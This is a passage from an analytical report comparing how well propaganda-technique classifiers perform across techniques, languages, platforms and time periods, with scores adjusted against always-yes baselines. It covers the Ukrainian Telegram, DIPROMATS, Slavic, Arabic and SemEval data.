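| Straw man | 207 | 0.287 | 0.07 | 0.30 |

The classifier's F1 is highest for loaded language, but only 0.10 above that of a rule that always answers yes. Its most impressive result is for glittering generalities, where its F1 is nearly three times the rule's. Among the more common techniques, it performs worst on clichés.

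Texty's model shows a similar pattern. It was most accurate on loaded language, glittering generalities, euphoria, FUD and appeal to fear, and less effective on bandwagon, whataboutism and straw man. Although the model is different, it was trained on the same annotators' labels, so its results don't show that the same techniques would be easy to detect in other datasets.

### Separating frequency from difficulty

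Akhynko and colleagues' classifier did worst on the rarest techniques, partly because it had few training examples of them. The training set contained roughly 2,000 posts with loaded language, but only 160 with whataboutism and 140 with straw man.

A classifier also gets a lower F1 on rarer techniques, even if its error rates stay the same. Suppose it finds 60% of true cases and wrongly flags 5% of other posts. If 120 of 1,000 posts contain the technique, it finds 72 of them and raises 44 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.61. If only 40 posts contain it, the classifier finds 24 and raises 48 false alarms, for an F1 of 0.43.

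The last column of the table removes this second effect by showing what each technique's F1 would be if the technique were as rare as whataboutism (4.1% of the test posts) and its error rates stayed the same. The calculation assumes precision and recall are equal, because Akhynko and colleagues report only F1. Euphoria's F1 drops from 0.55 to 0.37, and its lead over whataboutism shrinks from 0.25 to 0.07. Frequency could therefore explain most of that gap, even without counting the effect of extra training examples.

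The projected score for loaded language falls from 0.782 to 0.22. This projection is too pessimistic, because the threshold suits data in which half the posts contain loaded language, and a stricter one would work better if the technique were rare. Still, the 0.782 mostly reflects how common the technique is, so the classifier is unlikely to score close to that on posts by politicians who use loaded language in one post out of twenty.

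Frequency doesn't fully explain the differences in F1 score, though. Cherry picking, glittering generalities, euphoria and clichés each occur in 12% to 13% of the test posts and had similar numbers of training examples, yet their scores range from 0.33 to 0.64. Euphoria and clichés occur in the same number of test posts, but their scores differ by 0.22. Appeal to fear is rarer than clichés but scores higher. Either clichés are harder to recognise or the annotators labelled them less consistently, but we can't tell which without agreement figures.

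### What gives a technique away

Vocabulary is the most obvious clue to a propaganda technique. Texty's examples of loaded wording include an expletive at the start of a post and the phrase "potato fuhrer", both of which a classifier can recognise without analysing the argument. Name calling is often easy to recognise from its wording too, as when a post about a city council uses the word "vultures".

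Simple methods do surprisingly well. Melnychuk's best classifier based on short character sequences scored 0.36, about halfway between the always-yes rule's score and Team GA's. Akhynko and colleagues got 0.408 from a baseline that compared each post with labelled examples and added simple features such as the number of question marks. They reached 0.454 with a fine-tuned language model and a second classifier on top of it.

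Relying on vocabulary has drawbacks too. Khandoga and colleagues list wartime words with unusual meanings, such as "meat" for poorly trained, expendable soldiers. A model that has learned only the ordinary meaning will miss the contempt. They also tried a classifier with an explicit word list, which did better on their validation posts than on the test posts. The gap disappeared when they removed the list, so the classifier had probably memorised words that didn't help on the test posts.

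Unlike other techniques, straw man and whataboutism depend on what someone else said, so the words of a post alone may not be enough to identify them. The invented post "So Lind wants pensioners to freeze" is a straw man if Lind proposed a small cut to a heating subsidy, but a harsh though arguably fair summary if she proposed abolishing heating support altogether. Similarly, "And who closed the clinic in 2019?" is whataboutism in reply to a question about school budgets, but a reasonable question in a discussion of clinics.

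For this reason, Chee, Rubini and colleagues left straw man and red herring out of their list of 20 techniques in *Decoding Influence Narratives* (2026). They hand-coded tweets by ordinary users about the 2020 terror attacks in France, so their results don't include classifier scores for each technique. They cite earlier work on news from SemEval-2020, where F1 scores were above 0.60 for loaded language and name calling and below 0.30 for whataboutism and red herring. Loaded language and name calling were also far more common in that data, so these scores, like the Telegram scores, reflect both how hard a technique is to detect and how often it appears.

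The Telegram results only partly support the idea that techniques are harder to detect when they depend on context. Detection was slightly better for straw man and whataboutism than for bandwagon, which is about equally rare, even though a bandwagon appeal such as "everyone is already doing it" should be recognizable from the post alone.

Cherry picking means selecting convenient facts and ignoring the rest. It is much like card stacking, which Da San Martino and colleagues dropped because readers can't judge it from the text alone. Yet Akhynko and colleagues scored 0.467 on cherry picking, about twice the score from answering yes for every post. Rahman and Rahman's classifier correctly labelled 81% of the test posts that contained cherry picking (619 posts), compared with 70% for loaded language.

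The classifiers had no access to the facts that cherry-picked posts leave out, so they must have relied on features of the posts that tend to occur with the label, perhaps a topic, a style of reporting figures, or the habits of certain channels. This works as long as new posts resemble the ones they were trained on. A decent F1 on cherry picking therefore doesn't show that a classifier can recognise selective evidence, and the same may be true of its scores on straw man and whataboutism.

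Overlapping definitions cause further errors. Texty defines FUD as a type of appeal to fear, so a classifier has to separate a category from its own subcategory. Rahman and Rahman report 840 cases in which loaded language coincided with FUD in their comparison of true and predicted labels. Only 576 test posts contained FUD, so the 840 must be posts that the classifier labelled as FUD. It got 410 FUD labels right, so at least half of its FUD labels were wrong. For some of its charts, Texty combined FUD with appeal to fear, and glittering generalities with euphoria. Researchers who don't need the finer distinctions could do the same.

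### Tweets by diplomats

The main earlier test on official accounts is DIPROMATS, a shared task held in 2023 and 2024. *Overview of DIPROMATS 2023* (Moral, Marco and colleagues, 2023) describes 12,012 English and 9,591 Spanish tweets posted from January 2020 to March 2021 by government bodies, embassies, ambassadors and other officials of China, Russia, the United States and the European Union. The 2023 taxonomy had 15 techniques, including loaded language, name calling and doubt, but not slogans or appeal to values.

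Techniques were much rarer than on Telegram. About 23% of the English tweets and 20% of the Spanish ones contained at least one. Two of the 15 techniques, personal attacks and comparisons to Hitler, had no training examples. The labels seem fairly consistent. The two main annotators first labeled 100 tweets, with a kappa of 0.56 for techniques. After discussing their disagreements and revising the criteria, they reached 0.80 on a new sample of 231, counting only the six techniques that occurred more than once.

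The 2024 edition reused the tweets but cut the list to seven techniques: flag waving, appeals to popularity or tradition, name calling, appeal to fear, doubt, loaded language, and a combined category for hostile accusations and whataboutism. *Bilingual Propaganda Detection in Diplomats’ Tweets Using Language Models and Linguistic Features* (Modzelewski, Golik and Wierzbicki, 2024) describes the system that won the technique task in both languages. It used fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa-large for English and XLM-RoBERTa-large for Spanish.

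| Task | English | Always-yes, English | Spanish | Always-yes, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any technique, F1 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| Seven techniques, macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.08 to 0.18 | 0.52 | 0.06 to 0.17 |

The always-yes scores are estimates from the training data. The lower figure for techniques averages the seven techniques alone, and the higher one also counts "not propaganda" as a category, as the competition probably did. The classifier beat the always-yes rule by a wide margin on either figure. Its macro-F1 of 0.47 is close to Team GA's 0.494, but the two tests differ in their techniques, platforms and languages, so the similar scores don't mean that the tasks are equally hard.

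Detection scores from DIPROMATS are easy to misread. *UMUTEAM at DIPROMATS 2024* (García-Díaz, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.81 for English. This figure averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", and always answering "no" would score about 0.43. The 0.81 looks much better than another system's 0.69, but the official ranking put the two systems close together.

The organisers tested systems on tweets newer than the training tweets, which is harder than testing on a random split. García-Díaz and colleagues' main system scored a macro-F1 of 0.56 for techniques on English tweets held back from the training data, and 0.41 on the official test.

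Both teams report averages rather than a score for each technique. A score for doubt would be unreliable anyway. García-Díaz and colleagues count only 76 tweets with doubt and 213 with name calling among more than 8,000 English training tweets. At the same rate, the English test set would contain only about 30 cases of doubt.

Diplomats also tend to be less crude than Telegram bloggers. One of Moral and colleagues' examples of name calling is "The #US is the gravest threat to global strategic security and stability". It contains no insulting noun, so a classifier that relies on insults could easily miss it. Name calling, which has a reputation for being easy to detect, may therefore be harder to detect on official accounts.

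There has been little visible progress on this data since. ODESIA's *DIPROMATS 2024* results table is open to new entries, but for the seven techniques it lists only teams from the original competition. According to DIPROMATS 2024's *Task 1 Data*, the organisers keep the test labels private to prevent overfitting. This also makes it harder for outsiders to test newer models. Modzelewski and colleagues tried GPT-4o (2024) with four examples in the prompt, but only for detection. It scored 0.57 on English validation tweets, compared with 0.77 for their fine-tuned model.

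### Evidence for the five main techniques

Of the five techniques defined at the start, only loaded language has its own well-supported score on posts. The Telegram data has labels similar to two of the others.

| Technique | Closest label with a score on posts | F1 | Always-yes score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | Loaded language | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Appeal to values | Glittering generalities | 0.64 | 0.22 |
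| Doubt | FUD | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Name calling | None | – | – |
| Slogans | None | – | – |

The label "glittering generalities" is a fairly good substitute for "appeal to values", since both techniques rely on words like "freedom" and "justice". Unlike an appeal to values, though, a glittering generality doesn't have to support an idea and can simply sound good. A classifier trained to detect one technique would probably mark too many posts if it were used to detect the other.

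FUD is a worse substitute for doubt because it includes attempts to frighten people, and most of its named subtypes concern Ukraine's institutions and allies in wartime. "Is Lind ready for the finance ministry?" is a textbook example of doubt, but a classifier that learned FUD from posts about mobilisation and Western aid might not recognise it. The score of 0.53 is therefore weak evidence about how well classifiers detect doubt in an ordinary election campaign.

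The Telegram competition has no separate label for name calling and no close equivalent for slogans. Many insults there presumably count as loaded language, so the data can't be used to test whether a classifier can tell name calling from loaded language. Some slogans may also be thought-terminating clichés, which are meant to shut down further thought, but others, such as "Fund care, not cuts!", are demands. Apart from a small number of Russian Telegram texts in the Slavic corpus (see the next section), the scores for name calling and slogans come mainly from news articles and parliamentary debates.

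## How much does accuracy vary between languages?

Published scores differ a lot between languages. In a 2025 competition on five Slavic languages, the best macro-F1 for techniques ranged from 0.21 in Russian to 0.36 in Croatian. But many of these gaps shrink, and some reverse, once the scores are adjusted for how often annotators in each language found a technique. The remaining gaps are hard to attribute to language, because the kind of text, the annotators and the amount of training data usually differ too.

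### Learning in one language, labelling in another

A multilingual model such as XLM-RoBERTa uses the same token list and parameters for all its languages. During pretraining it learns to predict hidden words in each language, and words used in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors, even across languages. A model fine-tuned on Polish posts in which annotators marked "zdrajcy" (traitors) as name calling will probably also mark the Croatian equivalent, "izdajice", if the two words have similar vectors, even without any labelled Croatian posts in its training data.

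The alternative is to translate everything into English and use an English model. This worked less well for Hromadka and colleagues, but part of the difference came from the threshold. The multilingual model's micro-F1 was 0.047 higher at the default threshold of 0.5, but only 0.029 higher (0.487 against 0.458) when both models used 0.29. Translation is therefore a usable fallback for a language that a multilingual model handles badly.

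### Detection in five Slavic languages

The 2025 Slavic competition is the best source for comparing languages, because all teams worked with the same 25 techniques and the same guidelines. The organisers provided training paragraphs in Bulgarian (363), Polish (289), Russian (239) and Slovene (108), but none in Croatian. Most teams added older data, mainly news articles.

In their overview of the competition, Piskorski and colleagues report an F1 for detection without saying whether it is the F1 for "yes" or an average over "yes" and "no". Senichev, Boriskin and colleagues (2025), one of the competing teams, report a precision of 75.5% and a recall of 99.3% for Russian in *Gradient Flush at Slavic NLP 2025 Task*, and the test counts show that both figures refer to "yes". The harmonic mean of the two figures is 0.858, which matches the 0.86 in the official ranking. The official scores are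 therefore F1 for "yes" and can be compared directly with the always-yes rule.

| | Paragraphs with a technique | Best F1 | Always-yes score | Share of the distance to 1 covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 735 of 1,361 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 60% |
| Croatian | 34 of 74 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 89% |
| Polish | 462 of 729 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 55% |
| Russian | 444 of 590 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 8% |
| Slovene | 157 of 487 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 73% |

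The best Slovene system easily beat the always-yes rule, but the best Russian one barely did. In Russian, four of the seven teams and the organisers' baseline scored below the rule.

The Croatian F1 score of 0.96 is high but uncertain, because the test had only 74 paragraphs. The system made about three mistakes, and on a different sample of the same size it could easily have made one or eight, for an F1 of roughly 0.98 or 0.88.

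Senichev and colleagues' precision and recall, combined with the paragraph counts, show how often their system flagged paragraphs that contained no technique. The last column gives the F1 the system would have had if exactly half the paragraphs in each language contained a technique. The always-yes rule would then score 0.67.

| | F1 | True cases found | Other paragraphs wrongly flagged | F1 if half had a technique |
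|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish | 0.88 | 97% | 39% | 0.82 |
| Russian | 0.86 | 99% | 98% | 0.67 |
| Croatian | 0.85 | 88% | 18% | 0.86 |
| Bulgarian | 0.84 | 84% | 18% | 0.83 |
| Slovene | 0.81 | 89% | 15% | 0.87 |

Slovene rises from last place to first, and Russian falls from second place to last. The system came second in the Russian ranking by labelling about 584 of the 590 paragraphs as containing a technique. Senichev and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to a threshold that was too low. They chose the threshold for each language separately, using validation data. When most paragraphs contain a technique, this method can easily set the threshold too low, because labelling every paragraph as containing one already gives a high F1.

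### Naming the techniques

For technique classification, the overview gives the number of marked spans but not the number of paragraphs containing each technique. The last column shows the scores the always-yes rule would get if no technique were marked more than once in a paragraph. Its true micro and macro scores can't be much higher and are probably lower, since techniques often repeat within a paragraph.

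| | Best macro-F1 | Best micro-F1 | Always-yes score, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Croatian | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Polish | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Russian | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Slovene | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.09 |

Scores in every language, including Russian, are well above those of the always-yes rule. Croatian scores highest, but it also has the most labels, with 3.6 marked spans per paragraph compared with 1.1 in Slovene. Slovene's macro-F1 of 0.26 is about three times its always-yes score, while Croatian's 0.36 might be only one and a half times its own. Piskorski and colleagues conclude that performance is "still below usable levels" even for the easier techniques.

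The Croatian results show that a classifier can do fairly well in a language without labelled examples in that language. The best Croatian results on techniques came from an XLM-RoBERTa model that Senichev and colleagues trained on the official data in the other four languages, plus Russian and Polish texts from an earlier competition. They also trained a different model, Slavic BERT, on 913 examples machine-translated into Croatian. It reached a macro-F1 of 0.26, slightly below the 0.28 it reached when trained on about 17,000 untranslated examples in English, Russian and Polish. The Croatian debates were still similar to the training data, though, since they came from a parliament and Croatian is closely related to Slovene.

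### What are the Russian texts?

Russian is the only one of the five languages whose texts aren't parliamentary debates. The overview calls the Russian texts social media posts where it introduces the task, but news articles where it describes the test data and discusses the results. In their 2026 paper on the Slavic corpus, Piskorski and colleagues say the texts are posts from community-based Telegram channels.

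The two papers describe the same documents. The competition's 27 Russian training documents and 63 test documents add up to the 90 in the 2026 corpus, and the Bulgarian and Polish totals also match. The documents are therefore probably Telegram posts, but they average about 360 words, far longer than a typical tweet, and many may read like news. Senichev and colleagues thought that much of the Russian data came from pro-government media outlets. A low Russian score in this competition may be due more to the move from parliament to Telegram than to the Russian language.

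### Five techniques in three languages

The 2026 corpus paper also gives scores for individual techniques. Piskorski and colleagues fine-tuned a sentence-level model for each language and tested the models on 500 Bulgarian, 460 Polish and 500 Russian sentences. Each cell below gives the F1, the always-yes score in brackets, and the number of test sentences with the technique.

| | Bulgarian | Polish | Russian |
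|---|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.42 (0.14), 37 | 0.59 (0.17), 44 | 0.17 (0.22), 63 |
| Name calling | 0.68 (0.14), 38 | 0.27 (0.05), 11 | 0.27 (0.08), 22 |
| Doubt | 0.53 (0.22), 62 | 0.22 (0.11), 26 | 0.15 (0.08), 20 |
| Slogans | 0 (0.03), 7 | 0 (0.02), 5 | 0 (0.02), 6 |
| Appeal to values | 0 (0.03), 8 | 0.61 (0.08), 19 | 0.27 (0.07), 18 |
| All 25 techniques, macro-F1 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

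The Russian classifier did worse on loaded language than a rule that labels every sentence as loaded language. The Bulgarian and Polish classifiers have nearly the same macro-F1, but they perform well on different techniques.

F1 scores for appeal to values range from 0 in Bulgarian to 0.61 in Polish, but both scores are imprecise because they are based on so few cases. The classifier found none of the eight Bulgarian cases, but one that finds 30% of such appeals on average would still miss all eight about 6% of the time. The Polish score could mean, for example, that the classifier found 11 of 19 cases and raised six false alarms. Its true recall could then be anywhere from about 34% to 80%, which would correspond to an F1 between roughly 0.4 and 0.75 if the number of false alarms stayed the same.

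Some better evidence comes from a much simpler classifier in the same paper, which had to name the technique in spans that annotators had already marked. It used only short character sequences, but Piskorski and colleagues tested it on the whole corpus, so the counts are larger. Its F1 for appeal to values was 0.03 on 56 Bulgarian spans (always-yes score 0.04), 0.41 on 236 Polish spans (0.15) and 0.15 on 49 Russian spans (0.09). The Bulgarian weakness is therefore probably real. It is probably due more to the number of examples than to the language, since the fine-tuned model had 41 training sentences with appeals to values in Bulgarian and 176 in Polish.

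The three classifiers missed all 18 slogans between them, which would be unlikely if they typically found even one in six. Each classifier's result is weak evidence on its own, because it covers only five, six or seven slogans. Having more training examples doesn't seem to be enough to detect slogans. The Polish model found none despite having 86 training sentences with slogans, while it scored 0.61 on appeals to authority with 71 training sentences, though the appeals to authority test had only 12 cases.

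Comparing languages across a row also means comparing models, because Piskorski and colleagues used XLM-RoBERTa-large for Bulgarian, a Polish model for Polish and a Russian model for Russian. Some of the differences could come from the models or from how well the training settings suited them.

### Arabic tweets and news

Competitions for detecting propaganda in Arabic have run since 2022, when the data were all tweets from news organisations. According to *IITD at the WANLP 2022 Shared Task* (2022), there were 504 tweets for training and 323 for testing. The best system had a micro-F1 of 0.65 for identifying techniques.

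The next edition (Hasanain, Alam and colleagues, 2023, *ArAIEval Shared Task*) added paragraphs from news articles. Only 156 of its 503 test texts were tweets, and the official results combine both types, so we can't tell from them how well the systems worked on tweets.

| 2023 results | Best system | Most frequent label for every text |
|---|---|---|
| Any technique, accuracy | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Techniques, micro-F1 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
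| Techniques, macro-F1 | 0.25 | 0.03 |

The organisers call the first measure micro-F1, but for a single yes-or-no label micro-F1 equals accuracy, so these scores aren't comparable to the Slavic detection scores. The accuracy scores are also easy to overrate. Ojo, Adebanji and colleagues (2023), in *Legend at ArAIEval Shared Task*, call their XLM-RoBERTa approach "potent" based on a score of 0.64, which is lower than the score for answering yes every time.

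In the *ArAIEval Shared Task* (Hasanain, Hasan and colleagues, 2024), systems had to mark the span of each technique. The best of six teams scored 0.30 on an F1 measure that gives credit for partial overlaps, compared with 0.015 for a random baseline. Loaded language made up 62% of the test labels, so the score gives little evidence of how well systems detect the other 22 techniques.

The most recent Arabic results come from Kmainasi and colleagues, whose data also combine news and tweets. On spans, their best model scored 0.42 in Arabic and 0.26 in English. Marking the whole text as the most frequent technique scored 0.08 and 0.04. They also trained one model on both languages and reported its F1 for several techniques. The always-yes scores are again in brackets, followed by the number of test cases.

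| | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Loaded language | 0.80 (0.67), 675 | 0.44 (0.20), 441 |
| Name calling | 0.56 (0.27), 206 | 0.29 (0.14), 291 |
| Doubt | 0.08 (0.07), 46 | 0.14 (0.06), 119 |

The classifier scores much higher on loaded language in Arabic than in English, seemingly because half the Arabic texts contain it, compared with 11% of the English ones. If loaded language were as rare in Arabic as in English and the classifier's error rates stayed the same, its Arabic F1 would fall from 0.80 to about 0.46, almost the same as in English. For name calling, the same calculation lowers the Arabic F1 from 0.56 to about 0.43, so frequency explains only around half of the gap with English. Both calculations assume equal precision and recall. The model is nearly useless for detecting doubt in either language.

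### Transfer can work in one direction only

Kmainasi and colleagues also trained the same model on Arabic alone and on English alone, then tested each version in both languages. The table gives micro-F1 for techniques.

| Training data | Arabic test | English test |
|---|---|---|
| None (prompted only) | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| English | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Both | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| Most frequent label for every text | 0.47 | 0.16 |

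The model detected techniques in English equally well whether it was fine-tuned on Arabic or English, but fine-tuning on English made it much worse in Arabic than it had been before any fine-tuning.

The difference between the two directions of transfer is probably due to the models also learning how readily each team of annotators applied labels. Language similarity alone should make transfer work about equally well both ways. The annotators found techniques in a much larger share of the Arabic texts than of the English ones. A model trained on English learns to leave most texts unlabelled, so it misses most of the Arabic labels. A model trained on Arabic presumably labels too many English texts, and it scored lower on English detection than the English-trained model (0.61 against 0.71, averaging the F1 for "yes" and "no"). In identifying techniques, though, the true cases it found seem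 to have made up for the false alarms.

Examples in a prompt also transferred poorly between languages. Adding similar labelled texts from the same language raised the average score on development data to 0.50, while adding similar texts from the other language gave 0.43 at best, no better than random texts from the same language. Kmainasi and colleagues therefore recommend same-language examples, even if only a few are available.

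### Languages without training data in 2023

SemEval-2023, the news competition with 23 techniques, included three languages for which teams had no labelled data. Hromadka and colleagues trained one model on the other six languages and got the following micro-F1 scores.

| Languages with training data | Languages without |
|---|---|
| Italian 0.55, German 0.51, French 0.43, Polish 0.43, Russian 0.39, English 0.36 | Georgian 0.46, Spanish 0.38, Greek 0.27 |

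Georgian did better than four of the six languages the model was trained on, even though it is unrelated to all six and has its own alphabet. Greek had the lowest score, yet no other team did better on it. This suggests that the test sets differed in difficulty, or in how common the frequent techniques were. Without always-yes scores for each language, the ranking is weak evidence of which languages are hard. Even the English score of 0.36 may be weak, since Meguellati and colleagues' results suggest that giving every English paragraph the same few labels scores about 0.34.

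According to *CLaC at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023), a model trained mostly on English clearly beat the organisers' baseline in only three of the task's nine languages: English, Georgian and Greek.

### Data, genre, annotators or language?

In the 2026 corpus paper, Piskorski and colleagues suggest that their Russian classifier did badly because it had only about 1,100 training sentences, compared with about 3,000 for each of the other two languages. This is plausible for rare techniques. But the paper's prompted models, which had no labelled examples in any language, also did worst in Russian. Gemma 3's micro-F1 for the six broad groups was 0.40 in Bulgarian, 0.36 in Polish and 0.28 in Russian. A shortage of training data can't explain that gap, which is probably due in part to the Russian sentences having fewer labels.

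Adding Russian data didn't solve the problem either. In one experiment, Senichev and colleagues trained Slavic BERT on 5,556 Russian examples, more than in any other Slavic language. Most of these were translations or came from an earlier competition on news. The model's macro-F1 was 0.13 in Russian and 0.36 in Croatian, for which it had no training examples. The amount of data evidently matters less than whether it resembles the test texts.

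That points to genre as the cause. The organisers of the Slavic competition also attribute the low Russian scores to the difference between parliamentary debates and the Russian texts. Abir (2024), in *Nullpointer at ArAIEval Shared Task*, provides some support from within a single language, finding that an Arabic classifier improved when its input indicated whether a text was a tweet or a news paragraph.

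Differences between annotation teams are at least as plausible a cause. The separate teams for the Slavic corpus found a technique in 59% of the Russian sentences, 50% of the Bulgarian ones and 46% of the Polish ones. The Russian posts may contain more techniques, or the Russian team may have applied the definitions more loosely. Agreement within each team can't show which explanation is right. In Kmainasi and colleagues' data, annotators matched the final labels about equally well in Arabic and English (a gamma of 0.55 and 0.54), but two teams can each be consistent while applying the definitions differently.

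The best evidence that language itself matters comes from hate speech detection, a related task. *When Does Hate Transfer?* (Bokaei, Magdy and Webber, 2026) studied whether classifiers trained in one language work in another, using 14 languages. Linguistic similarity predicted successful transfer better than the other factors measured, including differences in dataset size and whether the data came from the same period. The strong Croatian results fit this pattern, but the Georgian ones don't. Hate speech may also depend more on particular words than propaganda techniques such as doubt do.

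To isolate the effect of language, researchers would need bilingual annotators to label the same kind of posts in two languages, and equal amounts of training data in each. The Ukrainian Telegram data come fairly close, because one team labelled both Ukrainian and Russian posts with the same ten techniques. Scoring the two languages separately, and adjusting for how common each technique is, would test the effect of language better than any of the comparisons above.

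## Does a classifier still work on another platform, topic or period?

Classifiers usually do worse on posts from a new source or platform than on posts like their training data, and sometimes they do barely better than a trivial rule. In two studies, classifiers trained on news articles nearly failed on Telegram posts and on Facebook ads. Training on a few hundred labelled sentences from the ads worked much better. There is less evidence on how quickly accuracy declines over time.

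### How familiar sources raise a score

Researchers normally collect posts, set some aside at random for testing and train the classifier on the rest. The test posts therefore share authors, topics and catchphrases with the training posts.

Suppose a dataset has 100 posts from each of ten Telegram channels. Two channels use loaded language in 90% of their posts and end every post with a distinctive sign-off. The other eight use loaded language in 10% of their posts. A classifier that has learned only to recognise the sign-offs labels all 200 posts from the two channels as loaded language, and 180 of those labels are correct. It misses the 80 posts with loaded language in the other channels, so its F1 is 0.78, compared with 0.41 for labelling every post as loaded language. On an eleventh channel without those sign-offs, it would never detect loaded language, and its F1 would be 0.

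*Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a study of common testing errors in machine learning, simulated data from several sources. Splitting the data at random gave higher scores than keeping whole sources out of the training data, especially when the sources were very different.

According to *SemEval-2021 Task 6*, Rashkin and colleagues trained a classifier in 2017 on articles they had labelled by outlet, so every article from a propaganda outlet counted as propaganda. The classifier worked well on articles from outlets in the training data but much worse on articles from other outlets.

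*Reliable News or Propagandist News?* (Faye, Icard and colleagues, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned RoBERTa model separated English articles by propaganda outlets from mainstream ones with 99.7% accuracy. A simple method based on word frequencies reached 98.5%, while always answering "propaganda" would be right about 76% of the time. Faye and colleagues suspected that these high scores wouldn't carry over to new data. All the propaganda articles came from five sources, so a classifier could do very well by recognising those websites.

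One study compared a random split of articles into training and test data with three stricter splits. The first kept whole outlets out of the training data, the second used left-leaning mainstream outlets for training and right-leaning ones for testing, and the third divided outlets by credibility. A classifier that also used an article's genre, its topic and a count of its persuasion techniques outperformed a similar one that used only the text. Technique labels may therefore help a propaganda detector work on unfamiliar outlets, even though these labels came from another classifier that makes errors.

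Recognising a post's source helps a classifier less with identifying techniques, because annotators label each post by its wording, not its publisher. But it still helps if some channels use a technique much more than others.

### The random split in the Telegram competition

For the 2025 competition on Ukrainian Telegram posts, Kyslyi and colleagues randomly divided the posts into five parts with nearly the same mix of techniques, then used two for training and three for testing. They didn't separate channels or dates, so posts from the same channel and month could end up in both sets.

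Teams' scores on the public and private test posts had a correlation of 0.995 for techniques. Systems that did well on one random sample therefore tended to do well on another from the same pool, but this correlation doesn't measure how well they would do on a new channel.

Kyslyi and colleagues acknowledge that the split doesn't reflect real use. They recommend that future competitions use different channels for training and testing, with the oldest posts for training and the newest for the private test. This would give a more realistic score, but it wouldn't show whether a drop in performance came from the new channels or the later dates. To find out, researchers would also need to test on posts from new channels in the same months, and on later posts from the same channels.

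### Does accuracy decline over time?

Studies of related tasks disagree about how much time matters. *It's about Time* (2023) tested classifiers on social media rumours and found that splitting the data at random raised their scores. Most posts about a rumour appear within a short period, so a random split puts posts about the same rumour in both the training and test data. The classifiers correctly classified most posts on familiar topics, and their errors were often on new topics.

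*Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets* (2021) trained classifiers on news from 2018 and tested them on news from each month of 2019. Accuracy didn't clearly fall as the gap grew, although it dropped a lot on unseen outlets. One explanation is that outlets keep their style for years, so a classifier that recognises an outlet will still do well a year later. The researchers warn that a longer gap or a major event such as COVID-19 could change the result.

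For propaganda techniques, the closest evidence is that García-Díaz and colleagues' system scored lower on the newer tweets in the DIPROMATS test. The difference in period may explain much of the drop, but the newer tweets could also have had a harder mix of techniques, and the result comes from only one system.

Some terms probably date faster than others. "Traitor" is an insult in any year, but "special operation" was a fairly neutral military term until the Russian government began using it for the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. *Automated multilingual detection of Pro-Kremlin propaganda in newspapers and Telegram posts* (Solopova, Popescu and colleagues, 2023) found that the phrase strongly indicated a pro-Kremlin article in the first weeks of the war. A classifier trained on posts from 2021 would not have learned that association.

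Language models may also change how people write political posts. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (2026) compared persuasive texts by people and by language models in six languages. Openly persuasive text from language models could be easier to detect than human writing, but their subtly persuasive text was consistently harder to detect. If campaigns use language models to write subtler posts, classifiers will probably miss more of them.

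### From news articles to Telegram posts

Solopova and colleagues tested how a classifier performs on another platform. They collected 18,229 news articles, mostly in Ukrainian, Russian, Romanian and English, from late February to early April 2022. They labelled each article pro-Kremlin or pro-Western according to its outlet, without reading it, and labelled posts from eight Telegram channels in the same way.

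One of their classifiers used a multilingual version of BERT, an encoder similar to XLM-RoBERTa. The other was a support vector machine that used features the researchers chose, such as negations, subordinate clauses and politically marked words. The table gives the reported F1, followed in brackets by the kappa between the classifier and the labels.

| Training data | Test data | BERT | Chosen features |
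|---|---|---|---|
| News | News | 0.93 (0.86) | 0.88 (0.75) |
| News | Telegram | 0.58 (0.17) | 0.64 (0.25) |
| News and Telegram | News and Telegram | 0.92 (0.81) | 0.88 (0.66) |

BERT's score of 0.58 is not much better than the 0.50 that giving every post the same label would probably score. The error counts show that the score is roughly the share of posts classified correctly, and the test seems to have had equal numbers of posts from each side. BERT apparently labelled about 88% of the posts pro-Kremlin, including four in five of those from Ukrainian channels.

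The Telegram posts were 10 to 20 times shorter than the articles, which could explain part of the failure. The classifier that used chosen features held up slightly better than BERT, but neither was usable.

Adding Telegram posts to the training data seems to have solved the problem, but the result doesn't show that the classifier would work on other Telegram channels. The test posts came from the same eight channels as the training posts, and the labels depended only on the channel, so a classifier could get every Telegram post right by recognising its channel.

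### From news articles to election ads

Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Detecting Persuasion on Social Media*, studied Facebook ads from the 2022 Australian federal election. They collected 56,958 ads that ran between March and June, averaging about four sentences each, and had 658 sentences labelled by hand.

A political scientist labelled the sentences for the five most common persuasion techniques. Three computer scientists checked some of them, with an agreement (kappa) of 0.86, and the political scientist's label stood wherever they disagreed. An earlier preprint by Meguellati and colleagues instead describes four independent annotators.

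For the experiment, the researchers reduced the labels to "persuasive" (368 sentences) and "neutral" (290). They used 493 sentences for training and 165 for testing, and compared models trained on these ads with models trained on the SemEval-2023 news articles. An earlier section described XLNet's weighted loss function. The table shows accuracy on the test sentences.

| Model | Trained on news | Trained on ads |
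|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 56% | 76% |
| Convolutional network | 55% | 79% |
| RoBERTa | 56% | 79% |
| DistilBERT | 58% | 80% |
| XLNet | 59% | 82% |
| Always "persuasive" | 56% | 56% |

None of the models trained on news did clearly better than always answering "persuasive". XLNet got 98 sentences right (59%), six more than that rule. With so few test sentences, its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 52% to 67%.

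Meguellati and colleagues attribute the drop from 82% to 59% to differences between news and social media, such as the ads' informal language and short, direct sentences. These probably matter, but the labelling schemes differed too. A news text counted as persuasive if it contained any of 23 techniques, while the political scientist looked for only five in the ads. Meguellati and colleagues argue that the other 18 are rare, at 1% to 3% each, but in their table of the news data, five of the 18 are above 6%, and all 18 together make up at least 39% of the labels.

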